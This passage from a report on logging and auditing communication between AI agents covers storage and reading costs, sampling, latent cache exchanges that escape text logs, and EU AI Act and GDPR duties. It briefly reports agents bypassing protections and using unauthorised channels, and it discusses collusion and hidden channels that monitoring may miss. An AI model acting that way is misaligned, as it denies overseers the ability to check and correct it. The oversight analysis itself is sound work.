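The fifth row uses the retention periods that the US government sets for its cloud services. The extra eighteen months add only about $216,000. The archive is slow, but that matters little for a complaint that takes weeks to settle.

Total tokens are an upper bound on text traffic between agents, probably a loose one, because they also include people's chats with assistants, the files coding agents read and models' reasoning. Nobody seems to have published what share passes between agents, so the 5 percent in the last row is only an illustration. The bound doesn't cover data that ordinary software passes between agents without a model reading it, because token counts leave that data out. Images, audio and other non-text exchanges can be far larger and need a separate estimate.

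The other assumptions could make the estimate too low or too high. Chinese or Hindi text needs about three bytes per character, and every message also includes identifiers and labels. But ordinary compression shrinks English text to perhaps a third of its size, and an operator may not need to buy three copies, since the price of cloud storage usually includes some duplication.

### Why raw logs swell

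Much of the text in these totals is the same text several times over. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it normally sends the whole conversation again at each turn. If every turn adds 500 tokens, the first request contains 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the hundredth 50,000. Together the hundred requests contain

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 500 × 5,050 = 2,525,000 tokens,

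although the conversation has only 50,000 distinct ones. A recorder that copied every request in full would store the text about 50 times over. The multiple grows with the length of the conversation: for n turns of equal length it is (n + 1)/2.

The amount of data to store therefore depends heavily on where traffic is captured. Probes on the encryption functions, such as AgentSight's, capture every request to the model with its full history. A recorder that copies only what the traveller's agent sends to the hotel's agent in Vienna may store each message just once, because A2A's task identifier lets a new message refer to earlier ones without repeating them.

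Deduplication avoids most of this waste. The recorder cuts the text into pieces, computes a hash of each piece and stores a piece only if its hash is new. For a piece it already has, it records only the hash. In the example, the full requests take up 10.1 megabytes and the distinct text 0.2 megabytes. If each request's log entry lists every earlier turn by its 32-byte hash, the 5,050 references add 0.16 megabytes, and the log is 96 percent smaller than the full requests. If each entry instead refers only to the one before it and adds what is new, the references take about 3 kilobytes and the reduction is 98 percent.

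If all of the 10^15 tokens came from conversations like this one, deduplication would reduce the 72 petabytes to about 1.4 and the monthly bill to less than $30,000. It would save less on real traffic, because agents shorten or summarise old history to save money, and even a changed timestamp gives a piece a new hash. When each company encrypts its records with its own key, identical texts no longer match, so each company has to deduplicate its own records before it encrypts them. Deduplication also makes erasure harder, since an operator who deletes one passage may break a hundred records that refer to it.

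### Reading costs more than storing

Someone also has to read at least some of the records. If a cheap language model reads text at $0.10 per million tokens, one pass over 10^15 tokens would cost $100 million a month, about 69 times the storage bill of $1.44 million. The ratio is the same at any volume because both costs are proportional to the number of tokens. A more capable model at $5 per million tokens would cost $5 billion a month for the same pass. These figures exclude the cost of the model's output, which is small if it returns only a verdict.

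A model that reads a finished 100-turn conversation once processes 50,000 tokens, for half a cent. If the model has to approve each turn before the agent proceeds, and gets the full history every time, it reads 2.5 million tokens, for 25 cents. AI providers often discount text that a model has recently processed, but live supervision still costs much more than reading afterwards, and it delays the agent.

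METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a proposal in October 2026 for alignment assessments, which examine whether a company's models behave as their developers intend. The proposal specifies a rate of about 400 million input tokens a minute. At $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost $40 a minute, $2,400 an hour or $1.73 million for a month of continuous use. At $5 per million, the month would cost $86 million. Storing the same text would cost much less. A month's 17 trillion tokens take up 69 terabytes, and keeping three copies of six months of text would cost about $25,000 a month. To read all of the assumed 10^15 tokens in a month, an organisation would need 58 times METR's rate.

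Few nonprofits could pay even the lower sum. A company could let the assessor use its models for free, but the assessor would then depend on the company for its main tool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, lists financial and operational independence from the company among its conditions for a good evaluator. Free use of the company's models would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

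Models are also not reliable enough to do all the reading. *Transect* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute that accompanies the paper by Pilditch and colleagues, warns that a model's judgements of a transcript can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers must check the passages behind them. Reconstructing a long run can take a lot of time and expertise. Putting the evaluation with 13 million tokens through the cheap model would cost $1.30, but a person reading all of it at 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks.

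Pilditch and colleagues add that analysts can choose among many models, instructions and categories, and that these choices can make the results hard to reproduce. Their software keeps the settings in a reusable file and links every label to the turns that support it. An auditor whose findings might be disputed would need to do something similar and store the outcome, so reading the traffic creates more records. These take up little space compared with the traffic, but someone has to design and maintain them.

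### Reading a sample

An operator who stores everything need not read everything. Reading a random 1 percent of 10^15 tokens costs $1 million a month, which brings the bill for reading below the bill for storage. How much misconduct the sample finds depends on how often the misconduct leaves a trace. If k conversations contain evidence of it and the operator picks each conversation with probability s, the chance of picking at least one of the k is

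P = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

With a 1 percent sample (s = 0.01), P is 1 percent for a single conversation and 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent, for ten.

| Conversations with evidence | Chance that a 1 percent sample includes at least one | Chance if the reader recognises 70 percent of what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 10 | 9.6 percent | 6.8 percent |
| 100 | 63.4 percent | 50.5 percent |
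| 300 | 95.1 percent | 87.8 percent |

Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding a fault that many customers run into, such as a hotel agent that regularly ignores requests for step-free rooms, but it is poor at finding a single conversation in which two hotels' agents agree to keep prices up. The formula also assumes that the choices are independent. If a hundred incriminating messages all belong to one conversation, and the operator samples whole conversations, the chance of finding any of them is still only 1 percent. Sampling separate messages would raise it to 63 percent, but the reader would then see each message without its context. Some patterns are visible only when the messages are read together. In the evaluation that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, for example, the agents spent their effort on operational work and on producing a manuscript, with little sign of a sustained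 stage of forming hypotheses.

Checking false alarms may cost more than running the model. If the average conversation has 50,000 tokens, 10^15 tokens make 20 billion conversations, and a 1 percent sample contains 200 million. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would produce 200,000 false alarms a month. If people spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would take 33,000 hours, or about 200 full-time staff. At $50 an hour for wages and overheads, that comes to $1.7 million, compared with $1 million for running the model.

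### Reading after an event

The alternative is to use the event log to choose which conversations to read. Ordinary software can search the log for a payment above a limit, a change of permissions, a failed request or a customer's complaint, and pass only the conversations with those events to a model. This search takes little computing power. The laptop in Khan and K S checked about 126,000 events a second. If the triggers select 0.5 percent of the traffic, the reading costs $500,000 a month, half as much as the 1 percent sample.

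It is hard to find triggers for review that are rare enough. One plausible trigger is an agent changing code and then handing back control without testing it. The final rules in Khan and K S flagged 224 of 893 code-editing episodes for this, and a blind check of 30 flagged cases found that the code had been verified in five. At those rates, an auditor would read a quarter of the traffic, for $25 million a month, and a sixth of the flags would be mistaken.

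Triggers also catch only the kinds of harm their designers expected. Reading a random sample of the conversations that set off no trigger gives the operator an estimate of how much the triggers miss, and over time it may turn up kinds of harm for which nobody had written a trigger. The sample adds little to the chance of catching a given harmful conversation. If triggers fire on 60 percent of harmful conversations, a 1 percent sample of the rest raises that chance to 60.4 percent, which probably wouldn't justify the expense by itself.

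A complaint is the most selective trigger for reading records. If the traveller in Vienna objects to the six steps and the hotel still has the conversation, an auditor can read that one conversation for well under a cent. Because nobody can know beforehand which conversation will lead to a complaint, it makes economic sense to store far more than anyone intends to read, at least as long as storage is the only cost of keeping the records.

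### Costs outside the formula

Storage is seldom the only cost, and several others, including search, are hard to estimate in advance. One copy of six months' traffic is 24 petabytes. A machine that reads a gigabyte a second would take 278 days to go through it, and a thousand such machines would take nearly seven hours. An index makes it unnecessary to read everything. To find one booking, an index of trace identifiers is enough, and it is small. An auditor who wants all conversations that mention wheelchairs would need an index of every word, which can grow to a substantial fraction of the size of the text. Moving the data also costs money. At $0.05 per gigabyte, transferring one full copy to an outside auditor would cost $1.2 million, close to the cost of a month's storage. The US database of stock orders has an actual budget, which will provide a check on estimates like these.

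Recorders also need maintenance. Khan and K S note that coding agents' transcripts differ between vendors, are incomplete, and change format without notice. Their prototype reads transcripts from one product. A company that uses five products needs five converters and must retest each one after every update, or its log may develop unnoticed gaps.

Security probably costs more than the disks. A store of content records collects credentials from everyone whose agents used it, so the operator has to restrict access, watch for intruders and replace exposed keys. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a single key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its servers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information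 in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. Its account does not involve a log, but it is relevant here because the transcripts in *Soei* held similar credentials.

Legal requests take up staff time. When a customer, a court or a regulator asks for records, someone has to confirm that the requester is entitled to them, find the right conversations and remove other people's information. At five hours each, a thousand requests a month would occupy about 30 people. Deduplicated and encrypted records take longer to assemble. An operator that keeps its records for longer is also likely to receive more requests, because it will still hold evidence relevant to older disputes.

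Checking messages before they are delivered makes the agents' users wait. If a model takes one second to approve each message, a negotiation of twenty messages lasts twenty seconds longer. Reading the messages afterwards adds no delay, but the money for a booking may be gone before anyone notices a fault. An operator can limit the delay by requiring prior approval only for payments and other steps that are hard to reverse.

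For a small company, fixed costs would matter more than storage. On the assumptions above, a firm whose agents process a billion tokens a month would pay $1.44 a month to store them and $100 to have the cheap model read them once. Converters, access controls and someone to answer requests cost roughly the same at a firm of any size. One working day a month at $400 would cost almost 280 times as much as the storage. Many firms would also start with little in place. Wang and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which 74 percent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents within two years, while 21 percent had a mature way of governing them.

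A large provider could spread the fixed costs over many customers and sell recording as a service. Small firms would then pay less, but their records would end up with a few large companies, which would become more attractive targets. Open-source users have less reason to buy such a service. *Soei*'s prototype needs only a laptop and the standard Python software, so a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home could keep a similar ledger for practically nothing. But the hobbyist would struggle to meet a legal duty to secure the full transcripts for a year and produce them on request, with no security staff or lawyer and perhaps only one copy, which could easily be lost if the laptop breaks.

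## Exchanges that a text log does not capture

The cost estimates above assume that agents send each other text, at about four bytes per token. Researchers have also built agents that instead send each other the numbers a model computes while processing text. A recorder can copy those numbers, but a person can't read them as they would read text.

### Taking over another model's cache

Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and a value, which holds the information the token then contributes. Neither changes once computed, so the software stores both in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. AI providers can charge less for text that a model has recently processed because they reuse this cache.

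When two agents communicate in text, the sender's model writes a message and the receiver's model computes keys and values for it. If both agents run the same model, the receiver's software can instead put the sender's cached keys and values in front of its own. The receiver's model then continues as though it had processed the sender's text itself, and there is no written message to log.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built one such system, LatentMAS. In one arrangement, four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver) work on a problem in turn, and only the solver writes text. Each of the others feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input, for up to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. In another arrangement, specialists in maths, science and code work separately and a summariser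 combines their results.

The tests covered nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming, with open Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the chain, LatentMAS was on average 4 times as fast as agents that exchanged text and generated 70.8 percent fewer tokens. With specialists, it was 4.3 times as fast and generated 83.7 percent fewer. On graduate-level science questions, a chain using the 8-billion-parameter model took 854 seconds a run instead of 5,771 and answered 45.5 percent correctly instead of 43.4. Zou and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 2.8 percent for the chain and 4.6 percent with specialists, but the individual results they list for the Qwen3 models are less impressive, averaging about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points.

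Two different models need a converter to exchange caches. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that translates the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds it to the receiver's own. Both models process the same question. The main tests paired a receiver of 0.6 billion parameters with each of three senders of 0.5 to 4 billion, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than with text, depending on the sender. Sending the cache was 3.5 and 1.5 times as fast as sending text for two of the senders. It was 14 times as fast for the third, but that sender often ignored its instructions and wrote very long text messages.

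Exchanging a cache is faster than exchanging text mostly because the sender doesn't have to write the text. In one pairing, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing 80 tokens. The cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the conversion.

Later work has tried to loosen the requirements. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of two models of different sizes without training, provided the caches have the same dimensions. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) translates between models of different designs, and notes that agents usually still communicate in text. Du, Wang and colleagues call their system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2026) a feasibility study.

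Commercial services store caches to save computation rather than to send messages. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes keeping them on disk or in ordinary memory so that the model need not process an agent's long history again at every request. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods, distinguishes this reuse from using caches as messages, which requires access to the inside of both models. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet normally gets only text back, so the method is available mainly to AI providers and to firms that run open models themselves.

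### The size of a cache record

The size of a cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Each layer keeps several separate sets of them, one per key-value head, and the head size is the count of numbers in each list. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2-byte numbers:

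2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

This model's cache takes up 81,920 times as much space per token as the text, which takes four bytes. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) calculates that an assistant handling 30,000 tokens a day would produce 3.59 terabytes of cache a year, against about 49 megabytes of text.

Newer designs need far less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shares one cache among several layers and stores it in 4-bit numbers, which brings the main part down to 890 bytes per token. (It also keeps a fixed amount for the most recent text.) The table applies these sizes to the first storage estimate above, for 10^15 tokens a month, and leaves its other assumptions unchanged:

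| What the recorder stores | Bytes per token | Multiple of text | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 1 | $1.44 million |
| Cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | about 220 | $320 million |
| Cache of DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 17,280 | $25 billion |
| Cache of Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 32,768 | $47 billion |
| Cache of Llama 3 70B | 327,680 | 81,920 | $118 billion |

A log would need to store caches only for the tokens that agents hand over in this form. If those were 5 percent of all tokens, this would cost $16 million a month with the most compact design and $5.9 billion a month with the largest. The choice of model therefore affects the cost more than any assumption about retention or copies.

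A hash of a cache is 32 bytes, the same size as a hash of a sentence, so the tamper-evident logs described earlier would work unchanged. They would prove which cache passed between two agents but not what it meant. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to detect changes to a cache in transit. Liu cites evidence that checking only the visible text can miss such changes.

### Reading it afterwards

A stored cache is of little use without the model that produced it. Kfir and Kfir point out that a cache becomes invalid when the model version, the settings or the way text is split into tokens changes. Liu notes that two models can have caches of the same shape whose numbers mean different things. An archive would therefore need a working copy of every model version its records came from, and a copy of Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes. With a closed model, the auditor would depend on the provider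 to keep the old version and run it.

An auditor with the right model may be able to recover a good deal from recorded internal states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts give different internal vectors, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from those vectors. An archive of internal states may therefore be as sensitive as the transcripts, even if it looks unreadable. But the proof applies to vectors that a model computes from text. The intermediate steps of a LatentMAS agent were never text, so they have no original wording to recover.

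It would be much cheaper to record the sender's input text and the exact model version, then recompute the cache if anyone needs it. In Kfir and Kfir's own system, the text is the permanent record and the software can rebuild the cache from it, although real hardware may produce slightly different numbers. The intermediate steps in LatentMAS involve no random choice, so an auditor should be able to recompute those too. But this works only if someone records at the sender. A gateway that receives only the cache does not have the text it came from, and in a chain of four agents the auditor would have to replay the whole chain from the start.

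### What a rule requiring readable messages would cost

A regulator could avoid these problems by requiring agents to communicate in a form people can read. Going by the two 2025 studies, agents that now exchange caches would then typically take 1.5 to 4 times as long and lose perhaps one to five percentage points of accuracy.

The loss of speed is easier to believe than the loss of accuracy. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested LatentMAS by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong problem. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this made almost no difference on standard benchmarks:

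| Benchmark | Right cache | Cache from another problem |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 93.7 percent | 93.7 percent |
| School science | 96.6 percent | 97.0 percent |
| Medical exam questions | 75.2 percent | 74.8 percent |

Replacing the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy to almost nothing, so the receiver was using the cache it was sent. But the receiver could solve these tasks alone, and the sender's reasoning about each problem added little. Any advantage over text may come from a general effect of having a cache, which developers might be able to reproduce without sending messages.

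The result was very different when the sender had four invented facts that the receiver needed. With a cache of those facts, the receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly, as it did when the facts were in its prompt as plain text. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it answered 365 correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Another model, Mistral Nemo, answered 85 percent correctly with the cache and nearly 100 percent with the text. Cheng and colleagues did not design the test to compare text with caches, but nothing in the results suggests that text would have lost information. They also ran the same test on the released version of Cache-to-Cache and detected no transfer of the sender's private facts, though Fu and colleagues had developed it for models that both see the question.

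Even the speed advantage depends on where the agents run. According to Liu, a cache transfer saves time only if setting it up and sending, converting and inserting the data take less time than writing and processing the text would. The cache for 2,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B is 655 megabytes, which takes over five seconds to send at one gigabit per second, while the same text is 8 kilobytes. Between companies, text may well be faster, and a rule requiring it would cause little delay. Inside a data centre, the transfer is much quicker, and the most compact caches (1.8 megabytes for 2,000 tokens) would be quick to send over the internet too.

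Companies on opposite sides of a deal have another reason to prefer text. In LatentMAS, the cache contains everything the sender has processed. If the traveller's agent in Vienna sent its cache to the hotel's agent to request a step-free room, it would also reveal the €300 ceiling. The rule would therefore mainly affect teams of agents within one company, where caches save the most time and a regulator would find it hardest to check.

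A ban on passing caches between programs would also block the ordinary reuse that makes long agent tasks affordable, so the rule would have to cover messages but not storage. Requiring a text field would not be enough, since A2A messages can carry raw bytes alongside text. For exchanges that need strict auditing, Liu suggests that the sender write a short readable commitment and bind it cryptographically to the cache that carries the detail. For a hotel booking, the commitment could state the price, the dates and step-free access.

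LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context. Zou and colleagues checked 100 maths problems by hand. When the final answer was right, the intermediate text was right in 77 of 80 cases, and when the answer was wrong, the text contained an error in 18 of 20. The text is therefore useful for finding mistakes, but it is weaker evidence of what one agent told another, because each agent writes it as a separate answer rather than translating the cache. The operator also pays for the tokens that the cache was meant to save.

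### The same meaning in other words

An auditor may also fail to find the relevant passage in a text log. Suppose the auditor of a hotel chain wants every conversation in which a guest asked for a step-free room. A search for "step-free" will miss "my client can't manage stairs" and "ground floor, please, unless the lift is working". Comparing hashes is even stricter because it finds only exact copies.

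To search by meaning, software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This can find the message about the client who can't manage stairs. It may also return "breakfast is down six steps, on the terrace", which is on the same subject but isn't a request. The auditor sets how close a match has to be, and a looser setting finds more requests but also raises more false alarms.

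When an auditor searches for something rare, false alarms soon outnumber real matches. Suppose 1,000 of the chain's million conversations contain such a request. A phrase search might find 400 of them with hardly any false alarms. A search by meaning might find 900, but if it also picks out 1 percent of the other 999,000 conversations, the auditor gets 10,890 results, of which about 8 percent are genuine. Checking them by hand at ten minutes each would take 1,815 hours. The cheap language model from the cost estimate could read them all for about $54, at 50,000 tokens per conversation, but it would also make mistakes.

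A false alarm is more serious when the search is for misconduct. During the negotiation in Vienna, the hotel's agent might write, "At €280 we are already in line with the other hotels on the square." This is ordinary bargaining, since anyone can look up the neighbours' prices. A search for price-fixing would probably flag it, because an actual agreement between hotels would use much the same words. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to know who received the message and how the hotel set its price.

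A search can also miss passages because it lacks context. Liu points out that messages often refer back with phrases such as "the previous step" or "that approach". If the traveller's agent writes "same kind of room as in March", neither search will connect the sentence with wheelchairs unless it also covers the March conversation. Text can also carry meaning that a reader of the log does not see.

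### What the record is still good for

Despite these gaps, the record is still useful, partly because operators can analyse it more than once. An operator who keeps the text can run a better model on it next year, or search it again once a complaint has shown what to look for. This is a reason to keep the original messages as well as the labels that today's software attaches to them. Reanalysis is possible only until the retention period ends, and for caches only as long as someone keeps the model that produced them.

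An auditor can also compare the messages with what the agents did. If the log contains a request for a step-free room and the reservation system shows a booking for a room up six steps, the mismatch is evidence of a fault, however the agent worded the request. If two hotels' prices start moving together after their agents exchange messages, the auditor has a reason to read those messages closely, even if no search flagged them.

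Investigators can compare even an unreadable cache with the receiving agent's behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues gave receivers the wrong cache in the test with invented facts, about 64 percent of the answers matched the facts in that cache, against 21 to 23 percent in a control. An investigator with the stored cache and the right model could run a similar test by having the receiving agent repeat its decision with the original cache and then with a substitute. Comparing the decisions would show whether the exchange affected the outcome, but not everything the exchange contained.

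Finally, a metadata record shows who dealt with whom, and when, whatever form the message took. It would also show unusually large transfers, such as several hundred megabytes sent during a negotiation over one hotel room, which an auditor could ask the hotel to explain. But it misses traffic on channels it does not cover, a problem US financial regulators faced when traders moved to private messaging.

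## The EU AI Act's logging duty and data protection law

Two European laws directly affect the logging of agents' messages. The AI Act will require providers and users of some AI systems to keep logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what information about people an organisation may keep, and for how long. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act but applies its own version of the GDPR.

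### What the AI Act requires

The Act requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to *Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Two groups of systems count as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. The second is AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys. An agent that books hotel rooms belongs to neither group, so nobody in the Vienna booking would have to log anything under the Act unless the payment company's agent also assessed the traveller's credit.

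The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider track the system's performance after it goes on sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

Suppose an employer's agent ranks job applicants and asks a university's agent to confirm an applicant's diploma. The check fails, and the applicant's rank falls. Given these purposes, the log should probably record the check, its result and the later change in rank, which the employer could do without keeping the text of either message. The university's agent only confirms diplomas, so it is probably not high-risk, and the Act may not require a log at that end.

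The Act prescribes the contents of a log in only one case, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, who verified the results, and the input data that led to a match. If a camera compared 50,000 faces with a list of wanted people and found three matches, the log would have to include only the three faces that matched.

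Providers must keep logs under activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and deployers must keep them under the sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Neither article obliges a company to obtain another company's logs, so the employer has no log to keep if the hiring agent runs on its provider's servers and the employer can't access the log.

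A cautious provider might record the messages anyway, because Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a misleading message from another agent could well be the event that created the risk. Technical standards may eventually specify how much detail is enough, but they are late, which is one reason none of these duties applies yet.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites that delay, along with slow preparation by national authorities, as grounds for amending the Act. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into products start on 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market before the new date must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must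 comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

An older hiring agent may therefore run for years without an Article 12 log. One purpose of that log is to detect substantial modifications, so without it a regulator may struggle to show that the agent has changed enough to come under the rules.

### The hotel booking under the GDPR

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, which covers nearly everything in the Vienna booking. The GDPR applies to the hotel's records wherever the traveller lives, because the hotel is in the EU. Suppose the traveller's agent also mentions a sister who will share the room and has a nut allergy. The sister never chose to use an agent and may not know that one has shared her health information.

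The hotel needs a legal basis for its log. It can process the dates and the price because it needs them to fulfil its contract with the traveller. But it can provide a room without an audit log, so for the log it would probably rely on its legitimate interests, for example in settling disputes. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), an organisation relying on legitimate interests has to identify its interest clearly, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

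The log may be necessary for some parts of the conversation and not for others. Only the text can show whether the traveller asked for a step-free room, so the hotel has a good reason to keep that sentence until a dispute is unlikely. It has no comparable reason to keep a second copy of the passport scan.

The hotel could ask for consent to the recording, but the traveller's agent might reply instead of the traveller. AEPD warns that an agent may consent on a user's behalf by mistake or because of an attack, and says agents should not give consent without some kind of control. The traveller also cannot simply consent for the sister.

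Even with a legal basis, the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not on the list. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the same protection applies to information from which someone can infer a sensitive fact, so a request for a room without steps may count as health data even if it never mentions a wheelchair. The exceptions include explicit consent and processing that is necessary for a legal claim. The legal claim exception should cover the conversation once the traveller complains, but it is much less clear that it covers every conversation without a complaint.

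Under purpose limitation, the hotel must specify why it collects the data and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If the log shows that the traveller's agent revealed the €300 ceiling, the hotel could not simply use that figure to set the price of the traveller's next stay. The UK regulator gives similar advice about agents in general. NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* quotes it as advising organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of the processing and reminding them that they "must have a justifiable reason" for an agent to access and use information.

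Data minimisation applies before anyone writes a log. AEPD gives the example of an agent that must check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which exposes all the other guests, or ask the organiser about that one employee. Similarly, the traveller's agent can ask for a room without steps and leave out the diagnosis, so that the diagnosis cannot end up in the hotel's log or anyone else's.

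The storage limitation principle requires the hotel to delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. A hotel with 1,000 bookings a month, made on average two months ahead, holds about 3,000 conversations at a time if it deletes each one a month after the stay. If it waits three years, the usual time limit for damages claims in Austria, it holds 38,000. Most guests who find six steps in front of their room will complain well within a month, so the hotel would rarely need the extra 35,000 conversations.

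The sister can also ask the hotel to erase what it holds about her. The hotel may refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation. But if the mere possibility of a claim were enough, the right to erasure would mean little, because almost any conversation could lead to a claim.

### When a legal duty justifies the log

The GDPR also allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. A company with such an obligation does not have to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it logs, because the legislature has already done so. But the obligation must come from EU or national law, and it justifies processing only the data that the law requires.

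| Record | Does a legal obligation justify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel's invoice, kept for seven years | Yes | Austrian tax law requires it |
| Hotel's conversation with the traveller's agent | No | The AI Act does not treat booking agents as high-risk |
| Event log of a new hiring agent in 2028 | Yes | Articles 12, 19 and 26 will then apply |
| The same event log today | No | The duty has not started |
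| Full text of all the hiring agent's messages in 2028 | Only where tracing a risk requires the text | The duty concerns relevant events |
| Log that follows an Internet-Draft or a voluntary standard | No | Neither is law |
| Log that only a US law requires | No | The obligation must come from EU or national law |

A company that gets a "no" in this table may still keep the record if it has another legal basis, but it has to justify that basis itself.

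Even where the AI Act requires a log, it does not clearly permit the log to contain health data. Regulation 2026/1744 extends to more companies an express legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such provision for logs. An employer whose hiring agent reads about an applicant's illness therefore cannot assume that the logging duty allows it to record that detail.

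The six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU data protection law. The GDPR does not specify a number of months, so it is uncertain when it would shorten the period. The most workable reading is probably that the operator keeps the log for six months but removes particular personal details sooner if the log can serve its purpose without them. An operator that keeps logs for twelve months, as in the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, would have to show that the system's purpose requires the longer period.

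### What the regulators say about logs

According to the AEPD, logs deter abuse and let an organisation trace what an agent did. It warns that they can also subject the agent's users to "hyper-surveillance", and that the operator may later reuse them for another purpose, such as adjusting a language model. A model that serves several parts of an organisation can collect information about the same people from all of them, along with data about outsiders unconnected to the task.

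A footnote in the AEPD guide distinguishes a risk, which may or may not occur, from a "critical impact", which is certain to occur. Its example of a critical impact is recording all of a person's communications, while a leak of the recordings would be a further risk. Better security makes a leak less likely, but it does not change the effect of the recording itself. The recording has to be proportionate to its purpose even if nobody steals the log.

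The guide's recommendations are hard to combine. To make agents traceable, the AEPD recommends recording the information handled, the sources consulted and the services used in all reasoning processes. To make a decision repeatable, it suggests also keeping the inputs, intermediate data and random settings. But elsewhere it advises operators to log only what adequate traceability and security require, to use pseudonyms and to set expiry dates.

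AEPD's "no log" policy for shared components resolves part of this tension. A language model that handles several activities would record only the origin and type of each request, and the content would go in each activity's own log. In the booking, the hotel would hold the conversation in its reservations log, and the company that supplies the model would keep no copy. Zero data retention contracts, under which an AI provider keeps none of a customer's inputs or outputs, follow the same idea. The policy reduces the number of copies and stops one supplier from accumulating the conversations of many hotels, but the hotel must still justify keeping its own record of the content.

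The AEPD also expects operators to design their logs so that people can exercise their data rights, including access, correction and erasure. To answer a request from the sister, the hotel would have to find her in a conversation that may never give her name. An index by booking would not be enough, so the hotel might need a more powerful search tool, which could itself be used to profile guests.

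The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, covers AI systems in general in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). The only risk the guidance lists under data minimisation is "indiscriminate collection and storage of personal data". It also lists incomplete erasure among the risks to people's rights. The Supervisor states that the document is not a set of compliance guidelines, so an institution could not use it to work out how long to keep an agent's log. But an institution that recorded everything in case it proved useful would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of indiscriminate collection and storage.

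The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been slower to take a position. Its January 2026 report on agents did not try to explain in detail how to reduce the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026). The report does contain an argument for keeping records. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* explains that organisations whose agents make decisions about people need to consider how those people can contest those decisions. A rejected job applicant would find this hard if nobody had recorded what the agent did.

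*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by October the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) said that in some reported cases agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". A log that covered only approved channels might well have missed the traffic on unauthorised ones.

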